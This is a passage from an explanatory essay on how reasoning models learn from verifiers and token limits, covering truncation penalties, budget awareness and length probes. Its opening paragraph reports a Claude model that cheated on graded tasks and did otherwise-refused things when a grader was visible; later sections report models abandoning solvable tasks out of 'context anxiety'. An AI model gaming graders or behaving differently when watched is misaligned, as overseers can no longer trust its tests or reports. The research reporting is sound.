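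The same change can show whether a solver has a habit in general or only when dealing with a verifier. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst flawed tasks they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading, where it refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, it did things it had otherwise refused to do. The training had evidently affected its behavior around graders much more than its behavior elsewhere.

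A habit that persists after the verifier changes is harder to interpret. Egashira and colleagues' models kept using the rewarded features even when a perfect verifier checked some of their work, because the features did no harm on that work. A better test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, each with a differently flawed verifier, and then check both with a perfect verifier. Errors that both copies make probably come from the model or the tasks, while errors that only one makes probably come from its verifier, if they recur when the training is repeated.

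A solver can hold an accurate belief about itself and still write whatever the verifier rewards, so beliefs need a different test. Before each task, the experimenter could ask the solver how likely its answer is to be right and how likely this verifier is to accept it. With the lenient verifier in the first example, a solver that understood the situation would answer 40 per cent and 46 per cent on average. If the experimenter then announced a switch to a perfect verifier, the solver would lower the second forecast to 40 per cent and leave the first unchanged. A solver that had mistaken its acceptance rate for its success rate would have answered 46 per cent to both questions, and would have no reason to change either forecast until the new verdicts came in.

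## What does being cut off during training teach a reasoning model?

A token limit can make a model fail a problem it has solved, because it runs out of tokens before giving the verifier an answer to check. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The model had 8,192 tokens to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. It factorised the equation within a few hundred tokens, then checked its cases repeatedly. Near the end it calculated the correct answer, 51 + 67 − 1 = 117, but it had written only as far as "answer is 11" when the tokens ran out. The program that extracts answers found none, so the attempt counted as wrong.

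In training, a penalty for being cut off would make everything the model had written less likely, including the correct algebra. Because the penalty falls only on long answers, it works like the consistent verifier flaws that Egashira and colleagues studied, which models do learn. It may usefully teach the model to stop rechecking the same case, but it may also discourage the long work that some problems need.

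### What a cutoff measures

Statisticians call a cutoff at *b* tokens a censored measurement, because it shows that the answer needed more than *b* tokens but not how many more. The model might have finished one token later, a hundred thousand tokens later, or never, if it was going in circles. The cutoff also doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound.

Treating censored lengths as complete ones gives the wrong picture. Suppose a solver makes ten attempts with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Six finish, after 2,500 tokens on average, and four hit the limit. The average length written is 3,100 tokens. But if an attempt is equally likely to finish at every token, the best estimate of the average length needed is the total number of tokens divided by the number of finished attempts:

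$$\frac{6 \times 2{,}500 + 4 \times 4{,}000}{6} \approx 5{,}170.$$

A solver that went by what it had written would underestimate its needs by 40 per cent.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, define the truncation rate as the share of answers whose natural length *L* exceeds the limit. If *F*(*b*) is the share that finish within *b* tokens, the truncation rate is 1 − *F*(*b*), and overall accuracy is

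$$\text{Acc}(b) = F(b)\,\alpha_c + (1 - F(b))\,\alpha_t,$$

where α<sub>c</sub> is the accuracy of finished answers and α<sub>t</sub> that of truncated ones. They gave Qwen3-8B 512 tokens for each of 1,319 word problems from GSM8K. The model finished 37.4 per cent of its answers, and 99.0 per cent of those were correct. Of the truncated ones, 31.8 per cent counted as correct, because a program searched the unfinished text for a likely answer, such as the last number. Together these give an accuracy of 56.9 per cent.

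The cutoffs were poor evidence about which problems the model could solve. With its reasoning mode switched off, the same model scored 93.1 per cent under the same limit. Even if all its mistakes in that mode fell on the problems it had earlier failed to finish, it could still answer 89 per cent of those. The cutoffs are good evidence that the model writes at length about easy problems.

The evidence is more mixed on harder problems. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that answers that reach the limit are the least accurate, partly because hard problems lead to long answers. Letting a model continue can help separate the effect of the cutoff from that of the problem's difficulty. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) cut attempts short on purpose and had the model continue from that point. Many attempts that had originally ended in a wrong answer were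 on a path to the right one. Some short attempts that had ended correctly seem to have been guesses, since continuing from 90 per cent of the way through often led to a wrong answer.

### How trainers score an unfinished answer

The simplest way to handle a truncated answer is to score it as a failure. *DUET* (2026) criticises this because it penalises a coherent partial solution as much as a wrong answer. Its method resembles a standard statistical remedy for censoring. The trainer stops most attempts that have produced no answer by a certain length, lets a random few run to their natural end, and reweights those few to represent the ones it stopped.

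A second treatment is to keep truncated attempts from directly changing the weights. *ScienceIDE* (2026) does this when training agents on scientific software, but still counts those attempts towards the group's average score.

The third is a graded penalty. *DAPO* gives a right answer 1 and any other −1, then adds a term that depends on the answer's length |*y*|:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

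The maximum length, *L*<sub>max</sub>, is 20,480 tokens, and the penalty applies over the last 4,096 of them (*L*<sub>cache</sub>), so it starts at 16,384. An answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through that interval and loses 0.5, so a correct one scores 0.5 instead of 1. An answer that is still unfinished at the limit scores −2, one point less than a short wrong answer.

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) also ranks running out of tokens below being wrong, with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an overlong one. To see what difference this makes, suppose a solver makes eight attempts, of which two are right, three are wrong and three hit the limit. GRPO then gives each attempt the following advantage (assuming that the finished answers are short and that no other rewards apply):

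| Treatment of truncated answers | Right | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Left out, but counted in the average | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| *DAPO*'s graded penalty | 1.61 | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 1.44 | 0.16 | −1.12 |

In the last row, training makes the wrong answers more likely because those attempts finished, while the others were cut off. This rewards a solver for stopping to guess when its reasoning runs long, so its guesses would not show that it thinks it has the answer.

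None of these treatments helps when every attempt hits the limit, because all the scores are then equal and the group has no effect on training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a first training run on a simple exercise in which a limit of 256 tokens cut off every attempt and the model learnt nothing. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, about 3 per cent of attempts were cut off and the average reward rose to 2.96 out of about 3. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) calls the problem reward starvation and proposes putting several problems into one prompt, so that two truncated attempts can still differ in how many problems they solved.

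The problem also biases what the model learns from the remaining tasks. In the runs that *DLER* (2025) analyses, many prompts yielded no reward because all 16 attempts were too long. Those that did yield rewards were mostly easy ones with short answers, and the model became so brief that it didn't use all of its allowed length.

### When leaving unfinished answers out helps

*DAPO* added its changes one at a time while training Qwen2.5-32B, and tested the model on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest. Plain GRPO scored 30 per cent, and leaving out truncated answers raised the score to 36. An unrelated change brought it to 38, the graded penalty raised it to 41, and further changes brought it to 50. The six-point gain is fairly convincing, but the three-point gain is less so, because the contest has only 30 problems and each figure appears to come from a single training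 run.

The best treatment seems to depend on how generous the limit is. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages, with limits of about 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens. At each stage they compared leaving truncated answers out with penalising them, and began the next stage from the better model. At 8,000 tokens, where about 30 per cent of answers initially hit the limit, leaving them out was clearly better. The advantage shrank at 16,000 and had nearly gone by 24,000. At 32,000, penalising them was better:

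| Final stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, tested at 32,000 tokens | 70.2% | 62.3% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Penalised, tested at 32,000 tokens | 71.4% | 63.5% | 53.5% | 48.0% |
| Left out, tested at 64,000 tokens | 72.4% | 64.5% | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| Penalised, tested at 64,000 tokens | 73.0% | 64.8% | 54.5% | 48.7% |

The differences on AIME are about what chance would produce, since Liu and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 0.7 points for each 2024 score. The differences on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, are somewhat larger. The penalty made the model more concise, but that model did no worse than the other when both had twice as many tokens.

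The token limit matters because it changes which answers get cut off. In other training runs on Qwen3-8B, excluding truncated answers helped much more with a limit of 8,000 tokens than with 20,000. Many of the answers that reached the longer limit were repeating themselves and would not have ended, while the shorter limit also cut off a lot of sound reasoning. A cutoff at 20,000 tokens was therefore better evidence that something had gone wrong.

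Penalizing truncated answers did not stop the model from repeating itself. When these answers counted as failures, endless repetition made up a growing share of them during training. When the trainers left them out, that share fell. Part of the growth may have occurred because the model had stopped writing sound long answers. Even so, a model can evidently learn to be brief on most problems without learning to notice when it is stuck.

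Leaving out every truncated answer also carries a risk. If the model is never penalized for running out of tokens, training puts little pressure on it to finish. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, found that leaving out all truncated answers made a coding model's answers grow quickly towards the token limit, while its performance rose early and then fell. They got better results by leaving out only a random share of the truncated answers, and only those whose last 128 tokens differed from the 128 before. This crude check for repetition gives the trainer some information that the cutoff alone does not.

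### Training under a limit and merely imposing one

Models adapt to a limit they train under. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of a model's answers exceeded a limit of 3,072 tokens at the start of training, and fewer did so later. A limit imposed on a model that has not adapted to it can be very costly. Zeng and colleagues compared the two cases on four sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen3-4B:

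| | Limit in the test | Average tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8,192 | 6,132 | 62.4% |
| Original model | 2,048 | 2,018 | 31.9% |
| Trained, first method | 8,192 | 1,886 | 61.0% |
| Trained, second method | 8,192 | 2,026 | 62.3% |

The shorter limit cut off 93.3 per cent of the original model's answers and halved its accuracy. The trained models used about as many tokens on average as the original but lost almost no accuracy.

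The comparison slightly favours the trained models, which could go past 2,048 tokens on hard problems and averaged 2,253 and 2,532 on AIME. They were trained with a limit of 4,096 tokens, but cutoffs were not the only reason they wrote briefly, because both methods also penalised low-confidence passages in answers that went over a length budget. Still, the looser limit can't easily explain a gap of about 30 points, given how little the trained models wrote.

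Larger models can do just as badly under a token limit they have not adapted to. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) first measured how many tokens each model used on AIME problems, then allowed it only a fraction of that number. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17 per cent, compared with 53 per cent when told to answer without reasoning. Grok 4.1 still solved 83 per cent with a tenth of its usual tokens. The effect of a cutoff therefore depends heavily on how a model uses its tokens, as well as on how hard the problems are.

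### Raising the limit after training

To find out what cutoffs alone teach, a trainer must train the model without a separate reward for brevity, then test it under other limits. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Budget Internalization* with three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, using standard GRPO and giving no reward to answers that hit the limit unfinished. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on 60 AIME problems, after training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

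| Limit in the test | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Trained on hard problems | 22.7% | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Trained on GSM8K | 2.8% | 20.7% | 52.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |

Training on hard problems with an 8,000-token limit raised the model's accuracy at that limit by 41 points but lowered it by 22 points when the model had eight times as many tokens. Testing only at the training limit would have missed the decline. The same reversal appeared in all 18 runs on hard mathematics problems, which covered the three models, two limits for each and three random seeds. The researchers call this lost ability to benefit from more tokens "budget internalization."

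The model trained on GSM8K had the same limit but kept most of its ability to use extra tokens. Its training problems needed less reasoning, so fewer answers hit the limit. A limit that never stops an answer has no effect on the rewards, so the model cannot learn anything about it.

Part of the improvement at short limits came from the model writing down an answer in time. When Zavidnyi and colleagues stopped the original model at 4,000 tokens and made it answer at once, its accuracy rose by 56.2 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On AIME, forcing an answer this way added only 8.9 points, while training under that limit added 34.8. So on the harder mathematics, training also taught the model to reason in fewer tokens.

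They then tried to undo the effect by deleting the trained model's final answer, adding the word "Wait" and letting it continue, up to four times. This did not improve its AIME results at 64,000 tokens. They conclude that training compressed the reasoning and did not just teach the model to stop early. The evidence is limited because the trained model added only about 2,600 tokens, while the original model used 27,000 on average. The trained model may still have tended to stop early when prompted to continue.

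Changing how the trainer treated truncated answers did not keep the gain at short token budgets while avoiding the loss at long ones. A graded penalty over the last 512 tokens did worse than plain GRPO at both budgets, with a gain of 35.0 points at 8,000 tokens and a loss of 28.8 at 64,000. Making the model answer whenever it hit the limit in training prevented most of the loss but also removed most of the gain.

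Further training under a longer limit may reverse the habit. In Liu and colleagues' first stage, the average answer shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4 to 44.6 per cent. When the second stage doubled the limit, answers grew longer again and accuracy reached 56.7 per cent, compared with 51.8 per cent for a model that skipped the first stage. Fewer of that model's answers hit the limit at the start, so it may have had less to unlearn.

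### Brevity, an estimate or the limit itself?

A model that writes less after training could have learnt any of three things. It may have learnt to be brief in general. It may have learnt to estimate how many tokens each problem will take, so that it picks a shorter method or guesses when the full solution would not fit. Or it may have learnt roughly where the limit is, and work normally until it gets close. Only the estimate would clearly be self-knowledge, because the number of tokens a problem takes depends on the solver. The limit is a fact about the training set-up, and a habit of brevity need not involve any knowledge.

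The average answer lengths suggest that the models did not learn the exact limit. After training with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 4,970 on AIME when it had 64,000 available, so many of its answers must have exceeded the training limit. Yet the limit clearly affected answer length. Doubling it from about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raised the average from 1,050 to 1,900 for Gemma4-E2B and from 1,010 to 1,970 for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B.

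The trained models still adjust their length to the task. The version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with an 8,000-token limit averaged 4,560 tokens on the science questions (down from 11,150 for the original model), 6,220 on AIME (from 27,320) and 8,310 on programming (from 38,320). At the longest limit, its accuracy was only 2.2 points lower than the original's on science and 1.0 lower on programming, so much of what it had stopped writing on those tasks was unnecessary. This pattern could come from a general habit of brevity or from estimating how many tokens each problem needs.

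Brevity alone does not seem to explain the loss at long limits. Zavidnyi and colleagues also trained models to imitate written solutions. Training on solutions they had artificially cut short reproduced the loss, while training on naturally short ones did not. This shows that a model can learn from short examples and still make use of extra tokens, although the comparison with reward training is inexact because GRPO never rewards an unfinished answer in their set-up.

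Raising the limit after training distinguishes a learnt habit from an external cap. It does not separate the three explanations, because a model not told about the new limit would behave as before under all three. A better test would be to fill the first 2,000 tokens of the model's reasoning with irrelevant text. A model that had learnt where the limit was would then spend about 2,000 fewer tokens on the problem before finishing, while one with a general habit of brevity would spend about as many as usual.

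To test whether a model has learnt to estimate how many tokens a problem will need, an experimenter could first record how many the original model needs for each problem when it has plenty. They could then train one copy with a limit of 4,000 tokens and another with a limit of 8,000. Problems that need about 6,000 tokens would be especially informative, because they fit only the higher limit. If the copies had learnt to estimate, the copy with the lower limit would choose a quicker method or a guess for these problems within its first few hundred tokens, and both copies would start easier problems in the same way.

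## Do models know how much budget they need and have left?

A model trained under a token limit may write briefly without having any idea how many tokens a problem needs. Researchers can test for such an estimate by asking the model for it or by looking for it in the model's activations. The results depend on which of three quantities they ask about: the budget the model is allowed (*B*), the amount it has used so far (*U*), or the amount it still needs (*N*). The model finishes in time if

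$$N \le B - U.$$

Suppose an operator allows 4,000 tokens for the phone-number program. The solver has used 2,500 and would need another 1,800 to finish, but has only 1,500 left. It would do better to submit a simpler program now than to carry on and be cut off.

The operator can tell the model *B* and *U* exactly, because *B* is a setting and a program can count *U*. Nobody knows *N* in advance, since it depends on what this solver will write and what goes wrong along the way. The solver therefore has to estimate *N*, and a good estimate would be self-knowledge.

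Without help, models are bad even at judging how much budget they have used. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which three models estimated the number of tokens in their context. With long contexts, they kept giving the same few values, such as 6,200 or 9,800. GPT-5.4 came closest, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. Token counts inserted in the text improved the estimates, especially when placed near the question.

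### What developers tell models

In 2025, Anthropic began automatically telling some models about their token budgets. According to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 received their total budget, usually 200,000 tokens, at the start of a conversation, and a count of tokens used and remaining after each tool call.

Anthropic has since moved away from automatic counts. The late November 2026 version of its *Context windows* lists only those two models as receiving them, whereas in October the company also listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. Most newer models are shown a budget only if a developer sets one. *Task budgets* describes this option, which gives the model a running countdown for the whole task. The countdown is advisory, and the model may overrun it to finish an action. A separate setting puts a hard limit on each response and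 cuts the model off when it reaches that limit.

Anthropic advises developers to choose a budget by running typical tasks without one and recording how many tokens the model uses. The estimate of *N* therefore comes from the developer's logs, and the model receives only the resulting budget.

Stating a budget once, with no running count, often has little effect. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on programming tasks. When the prompt asked for at most 8,000 tokens of reasoning, only one model went over that length much less often, with its rate falling from 36 to 22 per cent. Ending the reasoning by force worked better. One model gained almost 20 percentage points when the program made it answer by inserting the marker that ends its reasoning. Most of the attempts that used up the full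 32,000 tokens while still reasoning (94 per cent) had fallen into a repeating loop, and a model stuck in a loop is unlikely to act on a number it read at the start.

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a web-searching agent that knew neither its budget nor its usage. They limited how many times the agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could call each of two tools, one for searching and one for opening pages. They then added a tracker that reported the calls used and remaining after every step. The table shows averages per question on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

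| Calls allowed per tool | Tracker | Searches | Pages opened | Correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.9 | 0.6 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | No | 13.8 | 1.3 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 14.2 | 1.4 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 8.5 | 1.1 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ |

Without the tracker, the agent searched about as often with a limit of 100 calls as with a limit of 30. This is expected if an agent doesn't know its limit and usually stops before reaching it. The agent stopped because it had found what looked like an answer or had got stuck, so the result doesn't show that it would misuse information about its budget.

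Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 points with the tracker and a limit of 100, in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. Many of these gains are about as large as the variation between runs, but their consistency suggests a real effect. The count may not explain all of the improvement, because the tracker also came with advice on how to search at different budget levels and an instruction to make the best use of resources.

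Even with a tracker, the model must still estimate *N*. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes a prompt that gives an agent practice at this. Before each step, the agent must state how many tokens the step will take. Afterwards, it learns how many it used and how many are left. The agent therefore gets feedback on its forecast of its own token use after every step, without waiting for the task to succeed or fail.

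### Stopping with room to spare

Knowing about a limit can also make a model stop too soon. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes this problem in Devin, the company's coding agent. When Sonnet 4.5 seemed to estimate that it was near the end of its context window, it summarised its progress, took shortcuts and sometimes left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though the term need not imply any feeling. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, yet its estimates were very precise.

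A reminder at the start of the prompt wasn't enough to prevent this, and Cognition had to add another at the end. It also switched on the model's optional one-million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens, and the model then behaved normally.

Anthropic's budget messages probably explain why. With the larger window switched on, the stated budget was one million tokens, so the model would have read that at least 800,000 remained even when it reached Cognition's real limit. Its behaviour evidently depended more on the stated budget than on the amount of text in its context. The messages do not explain the underestimates, since a model that receives an exact count should not have to guess. Perhaps it guessed between updates, or training that penalised overlong answers had made it hurry. Cognition gives no figures on how often this happened, so its account is best read as an informed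 user's observation.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, set out to measure the behaviour with the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a stack of disks must go from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, a player moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

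$$M_n = 2M_{n-1} + 1 = 2^n - 1,$$

which gives 7 moves for three disks and 4,095 for twelve. The method never changes, but the answer gets very long because the model has to write out every move. Six models each received 270 puzzles with 2 to 12 disks. Other language models then read the reasoning and flagged remarks that the answer would be too long to write. A failure with such a remark counted as context anxiety, and any other failure as a lack of ability.

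The table compares the results with the length of a twelve-disk answer, using the researchers' figures of about 25 tokens per move for Claude models and 13 for the others.

| Model | Failures put down to context anxiety | Output limit (tokens) | Length of a twelve-disk answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 64,000 | 102,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 60,000 | 53,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 60,000 | 53,000 |
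| o4-mini | 19.7% | 128,000 | 53,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 64,000 | 102,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 65,536 | 53,000 |

The two Claude models were right about the largest puzzles, because the full answer would not have fitted within their token limits. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 would have had fewer than 7,000 tokens left for reasoning, if reasoning counted towards their limits. But the limits do not justify most of the giving up. Judging by Sonnet 3.7's accuracy at each size, about 35 per cent of its failures were on twelve-disk puzzles. Even if it was right to give up on all of those, at least 38 per cent of its failures came from giving up on answers that would have fitted.

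The smaller percentages are less reliable. In a sample of 50 pieces of reasoning, the automatic judges flagged 21 per cent of those that people had judged free of such worries. The figures for o4-mini, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini are all below that rate. People also agreed only moderately with each other about what counted as a worry.

Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the behaviour to models overestimating how many tokens a puzzle needs. Token estimates were about 24 per cent too high when a model had expressed the worry and about 19 per cent too low when it had not.

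However, the researchers got these estimates by showing the model its finished answer and telling it to count the tokens, leaving out the reasoning. This measures how well the model judges the length of text in front of it, which is part of *U*, but not its forecast of *N* when it decided whether to go on. If a model gave up after a few lines, its estimate for those lines doesn't show how long it expected the full answer to be. The result shows that overcounting and giving up tend to occur together. To establish that one causes the other, the researchers would have to ask for the estimate before the model started writing.

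Among attempts by the same model at the same number of disks, accuracy was 15 points lower when the worry appeared, and correct answers with the worry used about 2,300 more tokens. It is again unclear which causes which, since a model that has already gone wrong may be more likely to mention the length.

### Training the worry away

To test whether the behaviour could change, the team fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning from correct solutions that contained no such worried remarks. In one version, the training puzzles had even numbers of disks and the test puzzles had odd numbers. The share of attempts with these remarks fell from 28 to 12 per cent with five disks, and from 63 to 34 per cent with seven.

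Accuracy changed less, rising from 76.7 to 83.3 per cent with five disks (two more of 30 puzzles solved) and from 3.3 to 6.7 per cent with seven (one more of 30). A model trained on all correct solutions, including those with the worry, solved only 46.7 per cent of the five-disk puzzles, which is better evidence that training on the remarks themselves does harm.

On a different task, finding the shortest path through a small grid, training on reasoning without remarks about length raised accuracy from 3.3 to 30.0 per cent. Training on all correct solutions raised it to 23.3 per cent, so most of the gain didn't depend on leaving out the remarks. A model trained on reasoning without such remarks will also make fewer of them, whether or not its estimates improve. The drop in remarks is therefore weak evidence that the model became better at judging how much budget it needs.

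Later work uses the term more loosely. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) applies it to agents that can compact their context by replacing older text with a summary. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, Kimi first compacted at a median of 29 per cent of the budget, and Claude Opus at 16 per cent. When told to consider compacting only at 85 per cent, Kimi waited until a median of about 84 per cent. Models may compact early for reasons other than misjudging the space left. Many learn in training to keep their context short, and a shorter context takes less compute to process. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, Kimi processed 41 per cent fewer input tokens if it chose when to compact.

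### Forecasting the cost of a task

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could forecast how many tokens they would use on 500 real software issues. The models could explore the code before giving an estimate, but could not fix anything. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means a straight-line prediction from those forecasts would account for only about 15 per cent of the variation in use. Every model guessed too low, especially for input tokens, which can run into the millions because an agent rereads its growing context at every step.

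Some of this error is unavoidable, because the same model can use very different amounts of budget on the same issue, and a forecast can at best predict the middle of that range. When a model worked on the same issue four times, its highest budget use was on average about twice its lowest, and in extreme cases thirty times its lowest.

The forecasts may also depend more on the task than on the agent. Human experts' ratings of how long each issue would take a developer had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the agents' token use. This figure isn't directly comparable with the correlation for the agents' forecasts, because it is a different measure and uses averages over several runs, which are easier to predict. Still, there is no sign that the agents' forecasts of their own token use were better than the human ratings, which took no account of the agent. Two older Claude models also used more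 than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6 per cent as many.

An agent might do better once it has started work. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded complete runs by five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, web research, software repair and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run to the same model one turn at a time, told it what it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. If a successful run really needed another *R* tokens, a range from *a* to *b* that contained *R* scored

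$$1 - \frac{b-a}{R},$$

with a minimum of zero, and a range that missed *R* also scored zero. If the run needed 1,000 more tokens, a forecast of 800 to 1,200 would score 0.6. A forecast of 500 to 900 would score nothing, and neither would one of 100 to 2,000, which is too wide to be useful.

In all twenty combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On software repair, the ranges they predicted contained the true figure in 6.5 to 44.3 per cent of cases. Success at a task was a poor guide to forecasting skill. In web research, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most tasks (75.8 per cent), but its ranges contained the true figure only 23.1 per cent of the time, compared with 36.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

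The forecasts changed as the work went on but didn't reliably improve. On Sokoban, Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts of whether it would finish were much more accurate over the whole run than at the first turn, while Qwen3-235B's got worse on software repair. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. They mostly predicted failure only in the last fifth of the run.

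Even these late warnings were useful. Stopping a run as soon as the model called it impossible would have saved between 28 and 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a simple rule that assumed spending would continue at its average rate so far. The rule was often as good as the models at predicting cost, though the models were usually better at predicting the storage space they would need.

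Fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging feasibility on Sokoban from 25.5 to about 90 per cent. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and only needed to learn to express it, which may be too generous. There are two possible answers, so 25.5 per cent is worse than guessing, and if all the model's replies were valid, reversing them would have scored 74.5 per cent. A model could also score well by always answering "impossible" if most of the recorded runs failed. When the team used reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first, one resulting model always gave that answer.

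Precise forecasts were harder to teach. After both kinds of training, the model's predicted ranges contained the true figure 47 per cent of the time. On a different task, trained models earned only 17 to 36 per cent of the reward they had earned on the original task, so they had learnt mostly about the original task.

These results seem to conflict with the idea that models give up because they overestimate their needs, but the studies measured different quantities.

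| Source | What the model estimated | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| *Context Language Models* | Tokens in its context | Too low for Sonnet 4.6 |
| Igbinedion and colleagues | Tokens in its finished answer | Too high with the worry, too low without |
| Cognition | Tokens it had left | Too low |
| Bai and colleagues | Tokens a task would need | Too low |
| Lin and colleagues | Resources still needed, turn by turn | Mostly too low |

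A model could make several of these errors at once. If it underestimates its remaining budget, it tends to stop too early, and if it underestimates how much budget a task needs, it tends to carry on with a hopeless task. An operator can correct the first error by giving the model an accurate count of what is left, but correcting the second requires a better forecast of what the task will take.

### A length signal inside the model

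Models may hold more information about the length of their answers than they state. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict from a model's activations how many tokens remained in its answer. They mainly tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, always guessing the median gave an average error of 70 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. A probe that read the activations at the end of the question and then counted down by one per token had an error of 44. A probe that read the activations at every token had an error of 37, so the activations contained some new information as the answer progressed.

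The estimate can also rise. Reasoning models often write "Wait" when they are about to reconsider a step, which usually means more work. In 55 such cases from Qwen3-4B, the probe's estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at that word, and fell by 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. The model may be revising its forecast after noticing a mistake, or, as Merzouk and colleagues point out, the probe may simply have learnt that "Wait" tends to come before more text. In their example, the estimate jumped from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remained.

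They also pushed Llama's activations along the direction the probe had found. Depending on which way and how hard they pushed, the average answer ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 normally. The direction can therefore influence length, but this does not show that the model relies on it without the push. The team also did not push in random directions for comparison.

How could a model contain such a signal and still give poor estimates? In simplified form, a model's activations at one point in the text are a list of numbers, **h**, and it gives each possible next token *v* a score **u**<sub>v</sub> · **h**, where **u**<sub>v</sub> is a fixed list of weights for that token. If the length signal lies along a direction **w**, increasing it by an amount δ changes the token's score by

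$$\delta\,(\mathbf{u}_v \cdot \mathbf{w}).$$

This product may be large for the token that ends an answer and close to zero for the tokens that make up "300" or "5,000". The signal would then affect when the model stops but not the number it gives when asked. A probe can still read the signal because the researchers have trained the probe on the true lengths. Real models have many layers between the signal and the output, but training still has to connect the signal to the words.

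Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to forecast how many tokens it will need. People rarely write down how long their text will be, and a reward for correct answers does not depend on an accurate forecast. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, training also gave models little reason to state their confidence accurately until the reward included that accuracy.

Asking a model how many tokens it needs may also change its length signal, because the model has then begun a new, short reply and its activations may reflect the length of that reply. To report its earlier estimate, the model would have to retrieve it from activations further back in the text. Researchers could test whether the model's forecasts depend on the length signal by strengthening the signal partway through a task and then asking for a forecast. If the forecast rose, it would depend at least partly on the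 signal.

The probe has so far worked on answers of at most 1,024 tokens, and Merzouk and colleagues left out those that reached this limit. How much of its budget an agent uses also depends on error messages and search results it hasn't seen yet, so its activations may contain no comparable estimate for a long task. Even a perfect probe would predict how much the model is going to write, which may be less than the problem needs. For example, if a model is about to give up after 500 tokens on a puzzle that takes 25,000 to solve, the probe would predict 500.

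## Can feedback on errors tell a solver what kind of system it is?

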